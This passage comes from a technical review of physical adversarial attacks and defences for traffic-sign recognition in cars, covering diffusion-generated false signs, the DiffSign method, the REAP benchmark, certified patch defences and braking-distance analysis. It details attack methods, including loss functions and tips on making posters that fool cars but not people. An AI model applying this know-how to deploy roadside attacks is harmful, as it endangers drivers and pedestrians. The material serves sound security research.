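Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination. They are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)), and by the same calculation three successes are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues write that they can't compute the statistical significance of a single combination because its three results were identical. An exact bound like this one can still describe the uncertainty, because it doesn't require the results to vary.

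Pooling the drives gives firmer conclusions. If the drives were independent, FTE's failure on all 30 drives puts its average true success rate across these cars and signs below about 10%. The attacks on Car 1 failed on all 18 drives, which puts their average success rate over the six patterns below about 15%. This is good evidence that these attacks don't work on most cars under these conditions, but a particular pattern may still sometimes work on a particular car.

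The researchers stopped at three drives per sign for practical reasons. They had to put up each sign by hand, drive past it and circle back, and the 14 signs took over two hours per car. Thirty drives per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely in that time. They also argue that more drives would probably have given the same results, because the software gets many chances to detect the sign on every approach.

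The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with TSR sold in the United States in 2023. To get that figure, it added up the sales of all five named brands, although it tested cars from only four. Without the untested brand, the share falls to about 19% if that brand is Toyota and to about 30% if it is Mazda. The team also assumed that every car a brand sells has the same TSR system as the one model it tested. Even at 19%, the sample is broader than in earlier work, but 33.2% is not a reliable minimum.

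The four-car test also left out attacks that make a car read one sign as another. Wang and colleagues point out that memory's effect on these attacks would depend on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the attacker has to control the reading when the sign first comes into range. If later readings replace earlier ones, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work in the last stretch before the car passes it. A car that reads a stop sign differently at different distances might display both signs, together or in turn. The 6.67% figure therefore doesn't cover the best-known attack in the field, in which stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

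## Generated images that cars read as signs

Wang and colleagues point out that if a car remembers the signs it detects, an attacker needs it to detect a false sign only once. The attacker could print a copy of a stop sign, but people would recognize it too. An adversarial image has to make the car detect a sign where people see something else, such as a painting or an advertisement. Researchers have recently made such images with text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions.

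### Blue, square stop signs

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce a picture, using the written prompt to guide each step. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) kept the words "stop sign" in the prompt but added instructions to change four features that people rely on to recognise one: the shape ("square stop sign"), the colour ("blue stop sign"), the text ("hello" in place of "STOP") and the pattern (checkerboard paint).

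The group made 50 images for each combination of features and did the same for horses and fire hydrants. The dataset has since grown to 45,820 images of 15 kinds of object. The group ran five detectors trained on the COCO photographs and counted an image as a success if a detector found a stop sign with at least 50% confidence. The table gives the average over the five detectors for three diffusion models. The last column shows how many people saw a stop sign in the DeepFloyd images.

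| Feature changed | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF | People (DeepFloyd IF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

This attack doesn't require the detector's weights or scores, or any queries to it, and each image takes a few seconds to generate. But a blue octagon with "STOP" on it still has most of the features of a stop sign, so a detector accepting it isn't very surprising. The last row is a harder test, and its results vary widely around the averages. YOLOv5 found a stop sign in at most 6% of the images with all four features changed.

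Sato and colleagues think the pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but detectors associate with stop signs. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs processed to remove such patterns. Both recognized 93% of the images made with the plain prompt. When all four features were changed, the ordinary classifier still labelled 78% of the images as stop signs, and the one trained on processed photographs labelled 61%. The gap fits their explanation, but the classifier that should have been immune still showed most of the effect. They say the experiment doesn't settle the cause.

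### Eighty-two people and one Tesla

For the human results, 82 people in the United States answered yes or no to whether the object was in each picture. The paper's main claim is that detectors found a stop sign in 88% of the images, while 93% of people did not. Both numbers come from the "text" row.

The 7% may leave out many people who would have seen a stop sign of some sort. Only 65% of the participants said yes to photographs of real stop signs, compared with 88% for real fire hydrants, and the question's wording may be to blame. According to Ma and colleagues, who reused the question, it asked whether there was "a real" stop sign in the image, and the form was titled "AI Images' Realism Survey". Someone who recognized a picture as a fake stop sign could reasonably have answered no, which would also explain why 44% said no to the images made with the plain prompt.

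For the physical test, Sato's group printed 11 images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign for 8 of them (73%). The researchers had picked images that scored well on detectors, especially YOLOv5, so the rate doesn't apply to generated images in general.

Sato and colleagues list the prompts in a supplement. One image that fooled the car came from the prompt "spring green diamond shape stop sign with a diamond on it". Two others came from the prompt "stop sign", though the group says these pictures don't look like stop signs. DeepFloyd was the only diffusion model in the human study, and the only DeepFloyd image in the Tesla test failed, so the participants saw none of the images that fooled the car.

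The group also found that the printouts worked less reliably at different distances, and doubted that they were an immediate threat to fast-moving cars. Later tests on detectors support this doubt. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted the released images into six street scenes and ran three detectors on them. The average detection rate was 40 to 50%, depending on the scene, for images with the text changed, and 5 to 10% for those with all four features changed.

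Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, simulated 180 viewing angles and found that YOLOv5's confidence was highest from straight ahead and fell toward the sides. Adding "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" to the prompt made the results worse. They then used YOLOv5's scores to optimize the numerical representation of a made-up word so that prompts containing it would produce images that work from many angles. This raised the success rate in physical tests by about 82% relative to the plain prompts.

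### DiffSign

Ma and colleagues combined image generation with the kind of optimization that earlier attacks used on pixels. Their method, DiffSign, requires white-box access to a substitute detector, YOLOv5, and relies on transfer to reach anything else. For a false stop sign, the attacker might ask Stable Diffusion for a stop sign "with a ghost paint on it". The software then repeats four steps:

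1. Generate a picture from the current starting noise.
2. Run YOLOv5 on it. If the detector finds a stop sign, cut that part out. Otherwise keep the whole picture.
3. Change the size and angle at random and paste the result into a street scene.
4. Compute a loss and adjust the starting noise to reduce it.

The cropping keeps the optimizer from putting small stop signs in the picture's background, where they would be useless on a poster. DiffSign accounts for distance and angle through the random changes in the third step, which are another use of Expectation over Transformation.

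The loss has two parts. The detection loss uses only the boxes that overlap most with the pasted picture:

L_d = average over the kept boxes of max(0, T − P)²

P is a box's confidence in "stop sign" and T is the detector's threshold. With T = 0.5, boxes at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 contribute 0.09, 0.01 and 0 to the loss. A box above the threshold contributes nothing, so the optimizer is not rewarded for making the picture more like a stop sign than it needs to be.

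The second part keeps the picture close to the harmless half of the prompt. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns both the picture and the words into lists of numbers, a and b. The similarity loss is

L_s = 1 − cos(a, b)

where b represents only the words about the ghost, with "stop sign" taken out. The total is L_s + λ·L_d.

Tracing the gradient back through every denoising step would be slow, so DiffSign takes a shortcut. The standard theory of diffusion models relates a noisy image z to the finished picture x by

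z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is random noise and α is smaller the noisier the image. If ε is treated as fixed, x changes by 1/√α for each unit of change in z. The software therefore computes the gradient for the finished picture and multiplies it by 1/√α. An attack takes 27 minutes on one high-end graphics card, compared with 47 for Zhao's method and 63 for Jia's.

Ma's group removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the results in simulated street scenes. The full method had a success rate of 82.2% for the stop sign. Without the detection loss, the rate fell to 0.9%, so the generator alone contributed very little here. Without the similarity loss, it rose to 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the image.

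The same procedure produced a working Chinese 5 km/h sign in only 14.6% of cases, because Stable Diffusion was trained on few Chinese speed-limit signs. The group therefore started from a picture of the real sign. They ran the denoising backwards to find noise that would reproduce the picture, then replaced the words for the number in the prompt with words for something else, such as a robot. This raised the rate to 82.5%, compared with 65.7% when they started from an unrelated reference picture.

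### Posters at up to 30 metres

The group printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from several angles and from up to 30 metres away. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv5 detected the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny (18,000 lux) | Cloudy (7,000 lux) | Night (80 lux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

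Unlike a projection, a poster works well in full sun. The overall average is 83.3%, but it is a white-box figure.

Ma and colleagues also ran other detectors on the posters, though only from straight ahead on a sunny day. These are the shares of frames by distance:

| Distance | Stop, YOLO v4 | Stop, YOLO v11 | Stop, Faster R-CNN | 5 km/h, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
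| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 93% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 44% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| 20–25 m | 32% | 41% | 100% | 85% |
| 25–30 m | 17% | 62% | 100% | 70% |

These gaps would matter little on a car that stores the signs it detects, because every detector in the table detected the false sign in all frames over at least one stretch of the approach.

In 1,000 simulated scenes, DiffSign's stop sign fooled eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average. Zhao's poster fooled YOLO v3, the model used to compute it, 98.6% of the time, but its average was only 17.0%. Images made by Sato's method without the word "STOP" reached 15.3%. The comparison with Sato's method is a little unfair because Ma's group used DiffSign's prompt for both methods, while Sato's attack depends on finding prompts and images that happen to work. Still, DiffSign's high transfer rate across such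 different detectors is unusual in this field, and Ma and colleagues say they don't understand why it occurs.

### Two cars, two signs, no stop sign

The road tests covered one car from each of two leading brands, which the paper doesn't name. One of the cars didn't recognize stop signs, so the group mainly tested the false 5 km/h sign. It also tested a "Children Crossing" warning sign on one car. The group didn't test a false stop sign on either car, so the evidence for that case still comes from the Tesla printouts.

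On a sunny afternoon, the researchers placed the posters directly ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. After every pass, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that a stored sign couldn't count as a new success.

The false sign appeared on 97% of the drives. Ma and colleagues don't give the total, but the figure would fit 29 of 30 drives or 39 of 40. Even if it was 29 of 30, the true success rate for these posters on these cars is unlikely to be below about 85%. That is much firmer evidence than earlier tests provided with single drives or sets of three. But a drive can count as a success even if the poster worked on only part of the approach, so the rate doesn't show that the cars detected the signs from far away. The group recorded what the displays showed, but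 not whether either car slowed down.

The difference from the 6.67% in the four-car test comes mostly from comparing appearing attacks with hiding attacks. It doesn't show that cars have become easier to fool or that DiffSign could hide a sign.

### Whether people would overlook the posters

Ma's group showed pictures to 121 people and asked whether each picture contained a real sign of the given type and whether the picture was likely to appear in daily life.

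| Picture | Saw a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | no figure |
| Sato's method, with "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| Sato's method, without "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| Zhao's poster | 21% | 12% |
| Jia's sign | no figure | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

DiffSign's pictures look more natural than the noisy patterns of older attacks, but 59% of people didn't expect to come across one, and a fifth thought they were looking at a real sign. The only pictures most people found plausible were the ones most people also took for stop signs.

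In a second study with 100 people, the group changed one feature at a time, as Sato's had. Changing the text affected people most and the detector least. With the text changed, 19% of people recognized a stop sign, while the attack worked in 82% of simulated scenes. With the shape changed, 35% of people recognized the sign and the attack worked in 62% of scenes. An attacker who wants to mislead only the car would therefore do better to change the word and mostly keep the outline.

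Participants in both studies judged pictures rather than driving. Nobody asked them what they would do if they passed one of these images on a road, or whether they would report it. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes another study, in which 32 people rated artificially damaged signs as nearly as realistic as real ones, but the damaged signs were meant to look like signs.

### Optimized picture or loose copy

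A plain counterfeit sign would probably work on the same cars. Nassi's group had already fooled production systems with ordinary pictures of signs, which required no computation. DiffSign's advantage for an attacker is that far fewer people recognize the sign (21% instead of 90%), so the poster could pass for an advertisement or street art. Ma and colleagues add that such a poster wouldn't break traffic regulations, though they don't examine any country's laws.

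The group didn't road-test a crude look-alike, such as a speed-limit sign with a panda pasted over the number, so the tests don't show how much the optimization contributes. If the cars had accepted that too, the result would be better evidence that they check the inside of a red circle loosely than that adversarial patterns work. This is a real possibility, because the Mobileye device in Nassi's tests displayed 60 for a sign that read 69.

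*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, February 2026), a simulation study, did include this kind of control. It hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, chosen because the flower resembles a stop sign in colour and shape, and put the picture on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. The pattern was computed on YOLOv5, where it had a success rate of 32.6%, compared with 0.7% for the plain flower. A different model drove the simulated car, and there the pattern had no clear advantage over the plain flower. When two pedestrians walked together, each wearing half of the picture, the car stopped on 5 of 10 runs for the pattern, 3 for the plain flower and 1 for plain T-shirts. If the pattern had no effect, a gap at least as large as that between 5 and 3 would still occur about two times in three. With a single pedestrian, the car never stopped.

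That experiment didn't use DiffSign, whose patterns transfer much better, so it doesn't refute the 97%. It does show that resemblance can cause most of an effect that looks like a transferred attack. Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* announces another 2026 attack with generated images. Its success rate is up to 72.8%, but it uses graffiti to disrupt detection of real signs.

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated or disputed DiffSign's road tests. The existing work is also not very independent, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on Sato's study, the four-car test and DiffSign. Ma and colleagues say they will release their code and all their images, which would let others print the same posters and compare them with a crude copy in road tests.

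## Realistic benchmarks and defences

Wang's group needed more than two hours to test 14 printed signs on one car. Digital tests are much faster, but most paste a flat pattern onto a picture of a sign and ignore how shade or the sign's angle would change how the pattern looks. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark that falls between physical and digital tests. Its software draws a patch, a sticker-like perturbation confined to a small area, onto each sign in photographs of real streets, roughly as the camera would have recorded it.

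### Drawing a patch onto 14,651 signs

The benchmark covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world. For most signs, the software finds four reference points on the outline, such as corners, and uses them to compute a perspective transformation that tilts and shrinks a flat patch to match the sign. The team checked every sign by hand.

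The software then adjusts the patch to the light in the photograph:

patch′ = α · patch + β

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus β. If the two percentiles are 0.15 and 0.45 for a sign in the shade, then α is 0.30, and a black sticker gets the value 0.15 and a white one 0.45. The contrast between them is less than a third of what the attacker designed.

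To check the method, the team photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. The drawn patches differed from the real ones by about 0.11 in pixel value (root mean square). The pictures therefore look similar, but the team didn't report whether detectors react to them the same way.

The attacker in these tests has white-box access and computes one patch for each type of sign from five photographs. The patch has to work on other signs of that type. The smallest patch is 10 inches (25 cm) square, the medium one is 10 by 20 inches, and the largest consists of two medium ones. On the 36-inch stop sign that the benchmark assumes, the patches cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the surface. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled.

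| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Small | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| Medium | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Large | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The small patch raised the error rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. Only the large patch made the detectors fail on at least half of the signs.

### How far simpler simulations exaggerate

For comparison, Hingun and colleagues ran a simpler kind of simulation that was common in earlier work. They put a patch on a clean drawing of a sign, rotated the sign by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at random onto street photographs. This test used a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The attack success rate here is the share of signs that the detector recognized without the patch but not with it.

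| Patch | Faster R-CNN, simple / realistic | YOLOF, simple / realistic | DINO, simple / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| Medium | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Large | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

For octagonal signs, the small patch's success rate against Faster R-CNN fell from 97.5% in a simple simulation to 27.7% in the realistic benchmark, but for small diamond-shaped signs it fell only from 99.9% to 89.1%. A simple simulation therefore doesn't reliably show even which signs are most vulnerable.

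Lighting accounts for much of the difference. When the team left out the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Replacing the perspective transformation with simple shifting and scaling had less effect.

These results suggest that a sticker small enough to escape notice would usually fail. They don't contradict the outdoor successes of Eykholt's and Zhao's groups, whose patterns, as the REAP team points out, were close in size to the benchmark's largest patch. Stronger attacks may be possible, though. When the REAP team computed a separate patch for each sign, success against one hardened detector rose from 5% to 16%. No real attacker could tailor a patch to a single photograph in advance, but the increase shows that the standard patches are far from the strongest possible. The benchmark also counts each photograph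 once, whereas a car films the same sign many times as it approaches.

### Training on covered signs

The hardened detector had gone through adversarial training, which means that the training software attacks each image and then teaches the network the correct label for the result:

minimize over the weights:  average over images of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(f(x + δ), y) ]

How well a defence works depends heavily on which perturbations δ it allows for, usually faint changes to every pixel. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that this choice gave little protection against stickers, and instead allowed one small rectangle with any content. Their software slides a grey rectangle over the image to find where it raises the loss most, then uses gradients to fill it with the most harmful pattern it can find.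 For 32 by 32 pixel signs, the rectangle was 7 pixels square, about 5% of the image.

They trained a classifier of the LISA-CNN design in several ways and attacked it with simulated stickers in the positions Eykholt's group had used.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25% |
| Faint changes to every pixel | 97.0% | 42.5% |
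| Random noise, with a vote over noisy copies | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, ten likeliest positions | 95.8% | 84% |
| Rectangles, full search for the position | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The last row is impressive because the attack used several separate stickers, while the network had trained on only one rectangle at a time. But the classifier made almost six times as many errors on ordinary signs as before. The search that needs less compute gives somewhat less protection but avoids about half of that increase in errors.

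Protection also weakened as patches grew beyond the size used in training. With a square patch covering a quarter of the image, a network trained using the search that needed less computation classified 59% of images correctly, compared with 22% for an ordinary network. Wu and colleagues tested the sticker attack on only 40 stop signs, without printing any stickers. LISA-CNN was also the easiest network to attack in later comparisons, which left plenty of room for improvement.

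REAP extends this approach to detectors. After adversarial training, the small patch raised Faster R-CNN's error rate only from 3.1% to 3.8%, and YOLOF's from 21.0% to 22.5%. The large patch still made YOLOF fail on 57.7% of signs. These patches were computed on the hardened detectors, so the attacker knew the defence.

After training, DINO oddly failed less often on signs with a small patch (1.8%) than on ordinary signs (9.4%). Hingun and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to certain patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present, which would help in this benchmark but perhaps nowhere else. They say its robustness needs more research before anyone can fully trust it.

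The loss in ordinary accuracy is unclear. The paper's conclusion reports a loss of about 5 points of mean average precision, a standard summary score for detectors, but its results for 100 types of sign show no loss for any of the three.

### A guarantee for patches of limited size

Adversarial training has been tested only against attacks that researchers thought of. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size, whatever its content or position, can change the model's label for a given image.

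*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses a network whose internal features each depend on only a small window of the image, for example 17 by 17 pixels out of 224 by 224. A compact patch can then affect only a few features, so the attacker has to push those features to extreme values to change the result. For each class, the software finds the region with the most evidence for that class, removes it and adds up the rest. This removes extreme values, and modest ones have too little effect to change the result.

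The small windows make the network much less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchGuard labelled 54.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. It could guarantee a correct label for only 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this problem by covering parts of the image, without changing the classifier. As a simple example, take a sign that is a strip of six pixels, where an attacker can replace any two neighbouring pixels. The defender has five masks, which black out pixels 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, so one mask always covers both altered pixels. Suppose the classifier labels the clean strip "stop" under every mask and every pair of masks. The attacker alters pixels 3 and 4, and either altered pixel alone is enough to produce "speed limit 45".

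| Masked pixels | Label |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | speed limit 45 |
| 2–3 | speed limit 45 |
| 3–4 | stop |
| 4–5 | speed limit 45 |
| 5–6 | speed limit 45 |

A majority vote would choose the wrong label. PatchCleanser instead checks each label that differs from the majority. It keeps the mask that produced that label, adds each of the five masks in turn, and accepts the label if all five results match it. Here, the mask over pixels 3–4 covers the whole patch, so the classifier outputs "stop" all five times and PatchCleanser accepts that label.

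An attacker who knows the rule might try to create a false minority label, for example by making the strip look like "yield" when pixels 1–2 are covered. In the second round, one of the added masks covers pixels 3–4, so the label changes to "stop" and the software discards "yield". The attacker can't win in the first round either. If all five labels agree, they match the label from the mask that hides the patch, which is correct. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority and passes the second round.

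The proof therefore requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. With PatchCleanser, the best ImageNet classifier correctly labelled 83.9% of clean images, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%.

The defence's main drawback is that it is slow. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds on average to process one image, and a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres in that time. The inventors suggest running the defence on only some video frames or using several processors at once.

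### Why traffic signs are hard to certify

Masking is poorly suited to traffic signs because two signs may differ by only a single digit. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 test images from the German dataset in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. The guarantee covered a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in an image of 32 by 32, or 2.4% of its area. Each mask was 9 pixels square because the masks move across the image in steps of 5 pixels, and at least one must cover the whole patch wherever it is.

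With ordinary training, certified accuracy was 1.7% for a small network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. Covering the edge of a sign caused errors of about 3% in the small network, but a single mask near the centre raised its error rate to between 50 and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images could be certified for the small network.

Saxena's team then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of these masks, choosing central masks more often. The defence stayed the same, so the proof still applied.

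| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Ordinary signs, with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Signs with a computed patch, with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The full defence lowers ordinary accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, from 99.2% to 93.7%. The 60.0% figure is more reliable than the 85.7% because it holds against every patch of the stated size. The team measured the 85.7% using patches computed against the network without PatchCleanser, and an attacker who took the masks into account might lower it. Without any defence, the ordinary network correctly classified 76.6% of its patched signs, so PatchCleanser with ordinary training slightly reduced accuracy under attack.

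The guarantee also covers only small stickers. If a 30-inch stop sign fills the image, a square patch 5 pixels wide is less than 5 inches (12 cm) wide on the sign, half the width of REAP's smallest patch. Projections and shadows can cover far more of a sign.

### Scattered pixels

PatchGuard assumes that the attacker alters only one connected region of the image and that the defender knows the region's maximum size. Feng and colleagues attacked it with GRAPHITE, their label-only method, which can scatter altered pixels over the image. Scattered pixels reach many of the network's small windows, so the attacker can add a little false evidence to each without making any single region stand out.

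They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using PatchGuard's own network. Across 50 pairs of victim and target, the attacks produced the target label in 72.5% of simulated views, and each attack took about 153,000 queries. They narrowed the range of viewing angles and left out changes of light because the network performed poorly under those conditions even on clean images.

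The attack doesn't invalidate PatchGuard's proof, which assumes that the altered pixels form a single connected region of limited size. The attack scattered its changes across the image, and they covered 16.5% of it on average, whereas PatchGuard's published guarantees for these photographs stop at 2.4%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the attack's success came from scattering the changes and how much from altering a larger area.

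Road-sign attackers have little reason to respect either assumption. The stickers of 2017 were several separate rectangles, which a guarantee for one small patch doesn't cover. PatchCleanser can handle two patches, but its certified accuracy on a sample of ImageNet pictures was 45.8% against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch. The computation also grows quickly with the number of patches, because certifying against two means testing up to four masks at a time, and there are 58,905 ways to choose four masks from 36.

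### Comparing frames, cameras and maps

A consistency check looks for conflicts between the sign classifier's output and other information, without changing the classifier. *AD²* (2026) describes a network that compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and learns to detect when they are inconsistent. The network is meant for driving systems in which one model turns camera images into driving decisions.

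*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) compares the objects detected in successive frames, using laser-scanner data shared between vehicles rather than traffic-sign detections. It divides the number of objects detected in both frames by the number detected in either. This ratio stayed around 0.8 in normal driving and often dropped well below 0.3 when a malicious vehicle tampered with the shared data.

Comparing frames or camera views may not expose a printed pattern. Zhong's cardboard shadow produced the same wrong speed limit in almost every frame, so comparing frames would have revealed little inconsistency. Two cameras side by side would also film the same sticker. These checks seem better suited to attacks that flicker or work from only one angle, such as an infrared laser. The memory that Wang's group found in three production cars also uses earlier frames, but it helps against attacks that hide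 signs, not against false signs.

A map is a more independent check on the camera's readings, and Mobileye said autonomous vehicles would use one this way. But roadworks and new signs also cause conflicts between the camera and the map, and a car that always trusted the map would miss them. Radar or a laser scanner might expose some projected signs, but not stickers on a real sign.

False alarms are a drawback of checking signs for tampering. If one sign in a million has been tampered with and a check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary signs, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real attack. An alarm also doesn't tell the car what the sign says, and as Wu and colleagues point out, even perfect detection doesn't settle what the car should do next. Triggering the alarm might be enough for an attacker who only wants the car to ignore a stop sign.

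Ma and colleagues tried several existing defences on their generated signs. ContraNet, which compares what an image appears to show with the features behind the model's label, caught the pictures without text but missed those with text. NAPGuard, which looks for adversarial patches, had little effect because the pictures looked natural. The detector still found 97% of ordinary signs with NAPGuard in place.

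### The missing outdoor tests

Saxena's 60.0% is the strongest defence result on signs from 2025 and 2026 because it doesn't depend on a particular attack, but Saxena's team used only digital patches and left physical stickers to future work. LAMDA, a training method from MohajerAnsari and colleagues, needs no adversarial examples, but they tested it against three specific attacks, with the altered signs computed on two fixed classifiers. As of early December 2026, no group appears to have published an outdoor test of a sign defence from these two years.

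Outdoor use could help a defence, since REAP shows that real light weakens many patches, but it could also weaken PatchCleanser's guarantee. The proof requires every pixel outside the patch to stay the same, and a camera that adjusts its exposure or white balance to a bright sticker will slightly change the rest of the sign. The classifier would probably still recognise the sign after a small shift, but the certificate would no longer strictly apply. To test this, researchers would need to film the same sign with and without the sticker, using a camera on automatic settings and a sticker designed with PatchCleanser's masks in mind.

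## From a misread sign to a driving error

In some cars, a wrong label never reaches the controls, and in others it passes through several other systems before it affects the driving. Tracking software combines detections from many frames, planning software decides how to respond, a map may independently supply the sign's information, and in most cars a driver can step in.

### Cars that display signs and cars that obey them

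Nissan's *Traffic Sign Recognition* describes a system that shows detected signs on the dashboard to inform the driver. Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* describes one that also uses buzzers, and warns that the driver alone is responsible for safe driving. If an attack hides a sign from a car like this, the driver loses a reminder but can still see the sign. A false speed limit on the display could do more harm, because a driver who missed the real sign might believe it.

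Both makers combine the camera with navigation data on some models. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, if the camera doesn't recognize a speed-limit sign, the car displays the one stored in its navigation system. A hiding attack on that car might have no visible effect. This fallback wouldn't correct a misread sign, though, because it applies only when the camera recognizes nothing.

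Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, from the Model S manual, describes a beta function that slows the car to a stop at any stop sign it detects while the cruise control or automatic steering is on. The car displays a red line where it will stop. If no red line appears, the car doesn't slow down and the driver has to brake. Tesla warns that even its latest maps lack some stop signs, so the function relies heavily on the cameras.

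On such a car, a hiding attack could cause a driving error if the sign is missing from the map and the driver isn't paying attention. An appearing attack could make the car brake for a sign that isn't there, and the driver can't cancel the stop by briefly pressing the accelerator until the car has halted. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct either mistake.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

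Two years before its four-car test, Ningfei Wang's group simulated what happens after a detector misses a stop sign (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*). The group first filmed printed signs at a real roadside, from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. They divided that distance into nine bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band.

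They then ran a simulated car toward a stop sign and randomly deleted correct detections at the measured rates. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in one band, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there. The rest of the software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. They ran ten approaches at each speed, from 25 to 35 mph, and counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line.

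The group tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector. The attacks hid the sign from the detector in 5 to 71% of frames, averaging 45%. But at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, the attacks never made it cross the stop line.

Tracking explains part of this. A tracker typically starts following an object after detecting it in several consecutive frames (four in Apollo) and drops it only after missing it in several consecutive frames (six in Apollo). If a detector misses a sign in 60% of frames, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing it in any given run of six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. It is therefore hard to make the tracker drop a sign it is already following.

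The other part is braking distance, which for speed v and deceleration a is

d = v² / 2a

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop. An attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is closer than that. Zhao's stickers failed because YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

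The 71% figure for RP2 on YOLO v2 also greatly overstates the attack's strength. YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign beyond 20 metres, so a clean sign would have scored 66% on the same measure. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

However, the car avoided all violations only when it braked hard. The group also tried a gentler deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, which raises the braking distance at 35 mph from 20 metres to 36. Jia's original attack on YOLO v5, which caused no violations with hard braking, then caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. A car that brakes harder when it detects a sign late could avoid many of these violations.

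### Designing the attack around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacker computes the pattern, in a method they call SysAdv. The first change is to how the attacker chooses the sign's simulated size in the picture. Earlier attacks chose sizes evenly from a range, but a camera approaching at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is small. A sign that is 100 pixels wide at 5 metres is 50 pixels wide at 10 metres, 25 at 20 and 12.5 at 40, so the camera records four times as many frames while the sign grows from 12.5 to 25 pixels as while it grows from 50 to 100. SysAdv therefore chooses each size s with a probability proportional to 1/s².

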